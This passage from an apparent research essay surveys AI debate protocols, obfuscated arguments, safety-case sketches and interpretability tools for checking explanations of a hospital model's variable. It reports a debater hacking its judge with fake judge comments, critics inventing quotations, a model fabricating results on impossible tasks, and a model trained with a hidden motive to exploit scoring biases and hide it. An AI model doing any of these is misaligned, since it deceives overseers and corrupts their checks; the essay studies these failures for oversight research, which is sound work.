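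Her reason was that soundness had never been difficult, since a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem posed in 2020 was to tell obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look the same. In prover-estimator debate, an honest argument still loses if it is the kind that fails when any step is wrong.

Barnes saw two kinds of hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments will rarely matter in practice. They may be hard to construct for an arbitrary claim, and she thought it plausible that her own 2020 method would often fail. There may also usually be a compact, stable argument for whatever the debaters know. She gave translation without bilingual text as a counterexample, but thought such cases might be rare. Finally, the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on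 independent lines of evidence.

The other hope is for a protocol that can detect when an argument follows the debaters' understanding. In the factoring example from 2020, the debaters' mathematical concepts would help them find a mistake in the primality proof but not a factor. If a protocol could distinguish these cases, people could trust some arguments that are long and fragile, though this still wouldn't reveal everything a model knows.

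Irving agreed with her. He wanted more experiments with people, and datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he thought the studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at UK AISI, was less sure that the result changed so little. He argued that anyone who had not realised that the problem affects only completeness should learn a good deal from the result.

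Pfau also proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge cannot see, and they argue over whether it uses a certain theorem. They would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, because a different proof could be equally correct. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

### A safety case with an empty box

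A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and returns something like a research paper. The danger is that it might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. The argument has four main claims:

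1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well.
2. An AI that plays the game well gives few wrong answers.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the AI is in use.
4. A small number of errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that expands the entire argument tree and asks a judge about every leaf. The procedure would be far too large to run, but debate should give nearly the same answers. Because the match is only approximate, the procedure's answers must not change when its inputs change slightly. This requirement is the stability assumption. Buhl and colleagues left the box for its evidence blank in the diagram of the safety case.

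The full procedure could itself be wrong. It might miss truths that the AI knows only through learned rules of thumb. A dishonest prover could also define a term differently in different subclaims, as in the iceberg debates of 2019, and a judge who sees only one leaf would not notice. Cross-examination was designed to prevent this, but according to Buhl and colleagues, prover-estimator debate does not. They hope a later protocol will combine the two methods.

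They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Among other gaps, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model has not avoided good strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. They also say it is unresolved whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters.

The argument is designed for settings where it takes many errors to do serious harm. Asking what V means does not fit this well, because the hospital would ask once and then rely on the answer for every patient.

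### Independent evidence about V

Suppose the patient account is true in the invented hospital, and an honest Alice defends it by ruling out thirty routes by which staff concern could reach V. All thirty subclaims must be true, so ρ is 30. This is manageable for one round, but if each subclaim splits into thirty more, and each of those into another thirty, the number of debates is on the order of 27,000.

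Using the old definition of stability, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that an argument has a stable version whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement in it. The idea is to take a majority vote over the pieces, as von Neumann proposed for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Under the corrected definition, such votes do not stabilize an argument that needs every subclaim.

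Suppose Alice has nine tests for each of the thirty routes. In every draw, Bob picks one route at random and marks five of its nine tests false. His error about any single test is less than 2 percent, but the patient account comes out false every time. The value of ρ is now 54, higher than it was without the tests.

Alice needs evidence that supports the patient account as a whole. She might offer four findings:

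- V usually rises before staff enter anything.
- V stays high when one deletes all the staff entries.
- V was high for the few missed patients whom the hospital later discovered.
- V works equally well at a second hospital where staff keep their charts differently.

If all four of these findings are true and any three are enough to establish the account, ρ is 2. The case would still hold if one finding were wrong, and Bob could not defeat it by raising small doubts.

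The weak point is now the rule that three findings are enough, which depends on whether the findings could all mislead in the same way. Nurses worried about a patient might adjust the monitor at the bedside before writing anything down, and the model might detect this in the heart-rate trace. All four findings could then be true even though V follows the nurses' concern. The majority of nine independent tests that are each wrong 10 percent of the time is wrong about once in 1,100 cases, but if one fault makes all nine wrong together, the majority is wrong once in ten.

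Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that asking the judge more questions of the same kind cannot establish independence. Somebody has to understand how nurses, monitors and charts affect each other. Chen and colleagues suggest making a conclusion more robust by rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer from several people. This removes careless mistakes, but not mistakes that come from shared information, such as ten doctors missing the same patient because they all read the same chart.

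A true chart account is easier to defend, at least in part. To show that staff entries affect V, Alice needs only one route, such as a run in which V falls after somebody deletes the notes. If that finding is right, mistakes about the other 29 routes cannot overturn her claim, so ρ is 1. She must still show that V does not also respond to the patient's body in some other way. The protocol can therefore confirm one influence on V much more easily than it can rule out others.

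If the patient account is true but has no stable argument, Bob can defeat it and the hospital gets no answer. The same happens if the account is false and Alice's argument is obfuscated, so the hospital cannot conclude from a failed debate that the account is wrong. Training would also give Alice a reason to prefer claims with stable support. Instead of the patient account, she might say that V is high for most patients who will need intensive care within a day. Thousands of cases would support this, but it could be true under either account.

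## What experiments with language models show, 2023 to 2026

The prover-estimator theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but only experiments can show what trained models do in a debate. Since 2023, researchers have had language models debate about stories, programs, puzzles and mathematics. False answers often won, but a false answer can win without an obfuscated argument.

Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate obfuscation with a programmer who submits code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where they are, and the programmer probably can't either. An AI that wins a debate by defending such a program could have won for several reasons.

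| What the honest debater knew and did | Why the false answer won |
|---|---|
| Did not notice that the answer was false | The honest debater was too weak |
| Pointed to the real error, but the judge did not accept it | The judge was too weak, or the other side was more persuasive |
| Knew that the answer was false, but could not find the error | The argument was obfuscated |

Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the verdicts alone. They also need arguments long enough to hide an error and a debater with an incentive to do so.

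### Quotations from a hidden text

Much of the work in 2023 and 2024 used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Only the debaters could read the passage. In a version that Anthropic described in 2023, a program checked every quotation against the passage, and the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations. Training the debaters and the judge together raised the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67 percent.

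*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the other studies of this period. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, when a text was hidden from the judge, but when no text was hidden, debate did not reliably do better than letting the judge answer alone.

These experiments could hardly have detected an obfuscated argument. One quotation can often settle a dispute about a story, and a debater who has read the story can find it. Anthropic's debaters also never saw each other's arguments, so neither could search the other's for a flaw. As a defence against obfuscation, Anthropic's research plan let the judge leave a debate undecided when neither side had made a clear case, but in the experiment the judge had to pick one of two answers.

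### Training debaters against a weak judge

Some studies in 2026 came closer to the original proposal by using debate to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward comes from a judge who makes mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them instead of getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

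Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a critique of it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

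Without Bob, Alice soon learned to hack the judge. She inserted comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic, and 30 percent of the way through training she was doing this about 90 percent of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

| Source of the reward | Alice's highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
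| Judge, after a critique by Bob | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by only about two points. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on, whereas with the judge alone it fell. This stability is the more useful result because, on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

Bob won almost every debate with long critiques when he could write as much as he liked, and he did not become an honest critic. In a blog post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. They think Bob has an advantage because he sees her solution before he writes, while she must prepare for any critique. Limiting him to 150 words or fewer kept the training stable, but it might also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

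Bob behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fifty words. He routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply partly compensated for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent study in which Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model on easier problems. There too, the solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious attacks.

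Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly do not mind if Bob lies, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer. This approach makes sense if debate is used to train Alice. It is less helpful to a person at the hypothetical hospital who reads a debate about V and has to decide which debater to believe, since Bob may have invented the log entry he quotes.

### Whether Bob could find the error

A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues helps to separate the possible causes of a wrong verdict. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the right answers to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

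This looks like a failure of persuasion, because Bob could learn to recognise wrong answers but struggled to convince the judge that they were wrong. The result does not rule out obfuscation, since Bob might know that an answer is wrong without knowing which step failed. Kenton and colleagues did not measure how often he named the faulty step.

Their game also gave Bob little need to. The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right, so Bob could solve the problem himself and give a different number. The judge might then have to work out the answer too, which Kenton and colleagues point out is much harder than checking one faulty step.

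Alice had little reason to hide an error, either. In another experiment, the researchers told her to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, and sometimes even wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After more training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, presumably because a correct solution was easier to defend. In the human physics debates, by contrast, one debater always had to defend the false answer. An AI asked about V might be between these two cases, free to give the true account but finding a false one easier to defend.

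### The best of fifty critiques

In its first study of debate (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effects of training by selecting from many sampled outputs, which is cheaper than training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model acted as the judge, reading the exchange and estimating how likely each solution was to be correct. To imitate a proposer trained to get high ratings from the judge, the researchers picked the solution the judge rated highest out of ten. To imitate a trained critic, they picked the most damaging critique out of ten. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions from programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

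On the programming questions, optimising solutions against the judge alone won more favourable verdicts but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference in any of the three subjects. A reply to the critic improved accuracy on programming questions and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

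An obfuscated argument would also make better critics useless, because if nobody can find the error, the best of ten critiques is no more likely to identify it than the first. But better critics would also make no difference if the errors were so easy to find that an ordinary critique was enough, which is mainly how Arcadia Alignment interprets the result. On programs and puzzles, nearly all the solutions were correct once the model could reply to critiques, so few hidden errors remained. The results on formal proofs are less clear. The researchers could learn more by taking each wrong solution that still won and checking whether any of its 50 critiques identifies the real mistake.

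One of the study's limitations does resemble obfuscation. To save money, the researchers did not have the critic reason before writing its critique. The critique often named a flaw, retracted it, named another and eventually reached a real one. The critic could find the error, but the judge saw the false starts first and so had reason to distrust it.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied how good the judge has to be. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) paired strong debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) later added mathematics. A proposer gives a solution, a critic decides for itself whether to agree, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

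The judge's performance was measured by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In one setting, a judge that accepted every solution would be right 60.8 percent of the time but score only 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and proposer's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
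| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

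Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because debate clearly beat the version in which only the proposer argues. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well with the solution alone, so the critic only undid the harm from the proposer's one-sided defence.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the programming pairings that did not improve, the judge checked much less once the debate included a critic, and mostly summarised the two sides.

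Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. With Qwen3.5-122B debating on code and Qwen3.5-35B judging, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop is due to question difficulty, since a strong critic is wrong mostly on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just approves the critic's opinion. If so, when the critic cannot find the error in an argument, the judge would probably miss it too.

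The proposer in the experiment was trying to solve the problem, and nobody had to defend a false answer, so the experiment did not produce such arguments on purpose. A commenter objected that this was not adversarial debate, only a grader with some extra structure. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the game was not adversarial and said they also wanted to train models on a zero-sum version.

Programming also makes the critic's task easier, because one input on which a program fails proves it wrong, even if its logic is in one giant function and nobody can find the bug. An account of V can similarly make a false prediction about a patient, but the hospital's records contain very few patients for whom it does.

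Elasky and colleagues suggest testing their two conditions before relying on a debate. A hospital could watch whether its judges check what the critic says. The hospital would also need a set of accounts of internal variables already known to be true or false, to test whether the critic recognises false ones better than the judges do.

### People as judges

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, for example that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft and that it only supported exploratory research. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

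Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not clearly change among people who instead questioned a single AI (51.3 to 48.8 percent). Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Models benefited less consistently as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

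People's judgments improved, but their 57.6 percent accuracy is not far above the 50 percent they would get by guessing. The result is also weak evidence about obfuscation, because a debater with 300 words cannot build an argument that rests on a thousand separate claims. More importantly, the transcript gave people no sources to check, so an honest debater could name the exact error and still fail to convince them.

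Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied persuasion directly by having models debate who was guilty in short detective stories with known solutions. Both debaters knew the whole story and could not invent facts. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, repeating a first impression or including logical fallacies. The rewritten side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

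Among 369 people, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six language models towards that side and none the other way.

The debates with planted fallacies come closest to testing a hidden flaw. The estimated effect was 7.1 points in the expected direction, but the interval ran from about −4 to 18. The researchers planted the fallacies by rewriting one side's speeches and left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to expose them. The result therefore shows how readers respond to an unchallenged fallacy, but not whether a capable opponent could have found it.

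Rhetoric and obfuscation also need different remedies. Irving told a commenter that a systematic bias that people share could spoil even a full examination of every branch of an argument. An obfuscated argument succeeds because nobody can complete that examination. In the invented hospital, a judge impressed by clinical jargon could wrongly accept the patient account even after reading all 256 leaves of the explanation of V. A careful judge would reject the account after reading the false leaf, but might never reach that leaf.

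### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on the protocol designed to handle obfuscated arguments. They used QuALITY again, but both debaters had the passage. The prover first claims that a certain answer is correct, and the usual rounds of splitting and estimating follow. When the subclaims are simple enough, a larger model such as GPT-5-mini checks one of them several times, and the majority verdict counts.

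Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model. The researchers trained the estimator after every batch of debates, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between its probability and the larger model's judgment of the truth. For a subclaim judged true, an estimate of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.01 and an estimate of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25. They updated the prover only after every fifth batch, and rewarded it for finding subclaims the estimator got wrong and for splits that led to correct answers.

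Neither debater learned much in 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent, and its penalties fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it had access to the passage.

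Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that favour honesty in theory may not be learnable in practice. They call the failure structural, but their evidence is weak. They say in their abstract that the debaters exploited weaknesses in the estimator, but the prover barely changed, so it had not learned to exploit anything. Much larger models can write coherent subclaims, and Guan and Hou themselves list model size and limited computing power among the likely causes of the failure.

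Guan and Hou also tested a simplified version of the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. They worked from the 2025 preprint, before the July 2026 correction. The correction probably made no difference here, since it concerns how well an argument tolerates errors and these arguments were not coherent to begin with. Two other differences matter more. The original protocol requires the prover to say whether an estimate is too high or too low, and Guan and Hou describe no such step. The theory also requires only estimates that the prover cannot gain from, whereas Guan and Hou trained their estimator on verdicts about the subclaims, which nobody could supply for the hardest subclaims of an obfuscated argument.

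The experiment therefore doesn't show whether prover-estimator debate prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou say that their debates were too shallow for many of the cases where obfuscation arises, and that they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They recommend measuring it only after the training works on ordinary questions.

### What a sufficient experiment needs

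In their 2025 exchange about prover-estimator debate, Barnes and Irving discussed how to design experiments strong enough to detect obfuscated arguments. Irving thought there had been too little experimental work on the details because earlier studies were weak. Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to test whether a method gets the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many debates, so researchers can spend little on each one and have to keep it shallow.

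If judges are right 58 percent of the time, researchers need about 300 verdicts to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result showing that the judges aren't just guessing. If each debate takes an hour, as some of the physics debates did, that is 300 hours of judging. Researchers need fewer debates to reject a method if they require it to be right 90 percent of the time, as the physics team did. Eight wrong verdicts in 30 debates would be enough, because a method that met this standard would get at least that many wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers could use the time saved to study why those eight debates went wrong.

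The best way to distinguish obfuscation from persuasion is to ask the honest debater, after a wrong verdict, where the error was. If the debater identifies it correctly, the judge was at fault. If not, researchers can give the debater more time, or tell a second expert that the conclusion is false, and see whether either can find the mistake. None of the language-model experiments described above included this step.

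UK AISI has asked researchers to develop a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. It has also called for small trials to improve the design of human studies.

A literature search in December 2026 found no dataset of obfuscated arguments and no experiment designed to provoke them between language models. The paper with the closest title was *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) calls obfuscated arguments at least as relevant a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, but it collects ratings of arguments and critiques rather than arguments built to hide an error.

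Such a dataset would be hard to build because its creators would have to know where each error is while making sure that the debaters cannot find it. The errors would have to depend on questions that the debaters cannot answer, as in the factoring example. Planting mistakes in long texts would not be enough, since a model can find many of those by reading line by line. The dataset also might not last, because a stronger model might find errors that an earlier one could not.

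The same search found no debates about what a model's internal variables mean. In every experiment described here, the researchers could check the verdict against an answer they already had: the solution to a detective story, the right number or a program's test results. To run one of these experiments on V, researchers would first have to establish what V means without the debate.

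## Testing an explanation against the model itself

Another way to find out what V means is to run the hospital's network instead of relying on the debaters. An account of V implies that V will be high in some cases and low in others, and anyone with access to the network can check. They don't have to find a false step in an argument, but they will learn very little if the cases are badly chosen.

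### Three tests on V

The simplest test is to predict V for patients who weren't used to form the account. A person reads the account and a new patient's record, says whether V should be high, and then looks up its value. Suppose somebody proposes that V means "the patient is old". A few dozen new patients would show that this is wrong, because plenty of old patients are stable and have a low V. They would not distinguish the patient account from the chart account, which differ only about patients whose deterioration nobody recorded. Predicting V accurately also doesn't show whether the network uses it.

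Automated explanation started from this test. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2, and had a model guess each neuron's activity from the description alone. Most descriptions predicted the activity poorly. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, Cammarata's company, Goodfire, now reports automatic descriptions that do predict how neurons behave. testingthewaters also writes that people took up this research partly to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations, which a score on ordinary inputs does not measure.

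A second test changes V and leaves the patient's record alone. The researcher takes a stable patient, overwrites V with a high value, lets the network finish its calculation and reads the predicted risk of intensive care. If the risk does not change, the network is probably not using V as a sign of deterioration, whether or not that deterioration is recorded. If the risk rises, the result fits both accounts, because they disagree about what affects V, and this test only shows V's effect on the prediction.

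Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Their tool's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The tool's second model converted the old and new descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the real activation. Opus then wrote about "a ferocious mouse" instead of "a starving rabbit". This worked about half the time.

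Adding anything related to mice might make a model write "mouse", so the researchers' other experiment is more convincing. A user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) gave a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became more common, although neither word names a number. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and they could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

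Failed interventions are hard to interpret. In the rhyme experiment, Opus kept its original rhyme when the researchers replaced the whole activation instead of adding a difference. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failure can therefore mean that the description is false, that the researcher changed the wrong layer, or that the reconstruction was poor.

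The third test uses cases in which the rival accounts disagree. The hospital knows of very few cases in which staff missed a deteriorating patient, but it can create artificial ones by deleting the staff entries from the records of patients they did notice.

| Invented test | V or risk on the patient account | V or risk on the chart account |
|---|---|---|
| Read V for new charted cases | high if deteriorating | high if deteriorating |
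| Force V up for a stable patient | risk rises | risk rises |
| Delete the staff entries of a deteriorating patient | V stays high | V falls |
| Add a false note of concern for a stable patient | V stays low | V rises |

Suppose that, one time in ten, V moves for a reason that neither account covers. Each deletion then favours one account over the other by 9 to 1, and three independent deletions that agree favour it by 729 to 1.

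These odds compare only the two accounts. If V stays high after the deletion, that counts against the chart account, but V might still reflect the nurses' concern through something they did to the bedside monitor. An edited record can also mislead because it is unlike any real record. The network might process a failing patient's record with no staff entries for twelve hours as if it contained a data error.

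### Finding the cause of a mistake by editing the prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the third test for the behaviour of language models. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model looks for odd behaviour in them. It then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one.

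In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that adds a minimum to a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that a certain call returns values from 2 to 9, when the right range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The misleading names had caused the mistake. If Gemma simply couldn't do the arithmetic, renaming the parameters should have made no difference.

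An investigation costs about one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured changes but not the investigator's written explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or to leave out something important. This is sensible, since an edit can show that the names matter without ruling out other factors.

### Tools that put activations into words

Several tools now automatically produce explanations that a researcher can test. *LatentQA* describes a model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on about a million examples and also used them, without further training, on altered versions of the models whose activations they had been trained to interpret. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, the tool used in the rhyme experiment, describe an activation without being asked a question.

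Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see an advantage in not asking a question. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks its user is Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question. Rewording a question also changed the scores of the oracles they trained by about ten percent.

An unprompted description can be wrong too, even when a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding shows only that the text identifies the activation. In the invented hospital, a doctor sent to "the patient with pneumonia in the corner bed" will find the right patient even if that patient has heart failure instead.

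Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions misstate the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead report that invented content grows during training, and offer a training method that slows the growth. In Anthropic's tests, claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions in the text. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to verify any single claim.

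These measurements all concern claims about the input, which somebody can read. For claims about what a model believes, researchers can only check whether a tool's reports rise and fall when they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the tool's descriptions at fifty positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them mentioned that Opus might be undergoing a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of the 16 real tests they tried, including 7 in which Opus never wrote down any suspicion. They warn against reading the rates as probabilities, since in one test the tool found less suspicion than Opus had openly expressed.

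A tool can also leave something out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and reports blind spots for particular concepts. A description of V that never mentions staff records is therefore only weak evidence against the chart account.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the free-text answers from a set of published oracles were too generic to check. The paper also found cases where the confidence an oracle expressed in words gave almost no information about whether its answer was right.

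Penalising a tool for false claims can make its explanations vaguer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had two tools describe activations from a text about a Korean language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary tool placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The other, penalised for falsehoods throughout its training, described a "likely university setting". The second description is less likely to be false, but it rules out much less. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase of training made checkable claims more accurate with much less loss of detail.

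### Whether the text adds anything to the prompt

When a grader used Anthropic's descriptions of activations to answer classification questions about the inputs that produced them, it was right 83 percent of the time before the main phase of training and 86 percent after it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a model given the input itself would probably do well on all their tasks of this kind, so these scores help compare tools but don't show that the tools are needed.

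Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but cannot state. After removing texts that gave the answer away, they asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify bloggers' age groups from their posts, the periods of old books, and the native languages of English learners from their essays. They worded each question in 32 ways, sometimes showing Qwen the text and sometimes only descriptions of its own activations at a few points in the text. With almost every wording, Qwen did better from the descriptions than from the text.

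So the descriptions revealed something that Qwen's own answers did not. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when it just read the texts, which leaves less for a description to add. A hospital might learn as much from having a better doctor read the charts as from a description of V.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter comparison between tools and careful reading. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. In some runs Opus could also consult a tool up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, which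 splits an activation into a few active features with short, automatically generated labels.

None of the tools improved the predictions overall. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after an automated overnight search for better ways to use the tools. The tools did help in some cases. On the programming mistake, one description mentioned a random integer "between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. At other times the descriptions missed the cause or suggested a wrong one. They nearly always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but where the feature did cause the behaviour, they stated this explicitly for only 0.6 percent of the claims.

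This matters for V because the two accounts differ over a cause. A tool might describe V as "deteriorating patient, nurse's note, hourly readings", which would fit either account. The person could learn far more by deleting the note and running the network again.

Karvonen and colleagues say that their cases were simpler than the ones Anthropic investigates before releasing a model, and that those investigators often want to know what a model believed. But they add that claims about belief tend to suggest a cause. If a model broke a rule because it thought it had permission, we would expect it to obey the rule when it thinks it has no permission. They conclude that a causal claim based on such a tool is only suggestive evidence.

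They had more success when they trained two models to predict, one edit at a time, whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. Both models became much better at this, and also at telling whether a planted hint had influenced an answer, which they had not been trained to do. Training models to explain their behaviour freely gave weaker and mixed results. Li and colleagues had earlier trained models on related questions, such as which words in the input influenced the output, and found some generalisation from tens of thousands of examples. An advantage of yes-or-no predictions about a single edit is that anybody can check them by making the edit.

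### Models with planted properties

Researchers can put a known answer into the model themselves, much as Bob would in a trapdoor challenge. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to keep one word secret. The tool described an activation at the start of the model's reply, and another model had three guesses at the word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the secret showed up more reliably in layers earlier than the one the tool was trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how each altered model's activations differed from the original's, and recovered the word for most of the models.

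In a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI investigator then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases. With a natural language autoencoder, the investigator could do this without seeing any of the training data. Researchers had not reliably managed this with earlier tools. But a tool that read a later layer found no mention of scoring systems, and investigators with the tool did not uncover significantly more of the odd behaviours.

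Bazzani and Mossing also built 62 office tasks that were impossible to complete, and kept the ones in which Qwen reliably invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations revealed the invention, with phrases such as "mock license records". About 1 percent of honest transcripts set off a false alarm. If one transcript in a thousand contained an invention, a thousand transcripts would produce about ten false alarms and at most one true one. Scores on this test also differed so much between training runs that they did not use it to compare tools.

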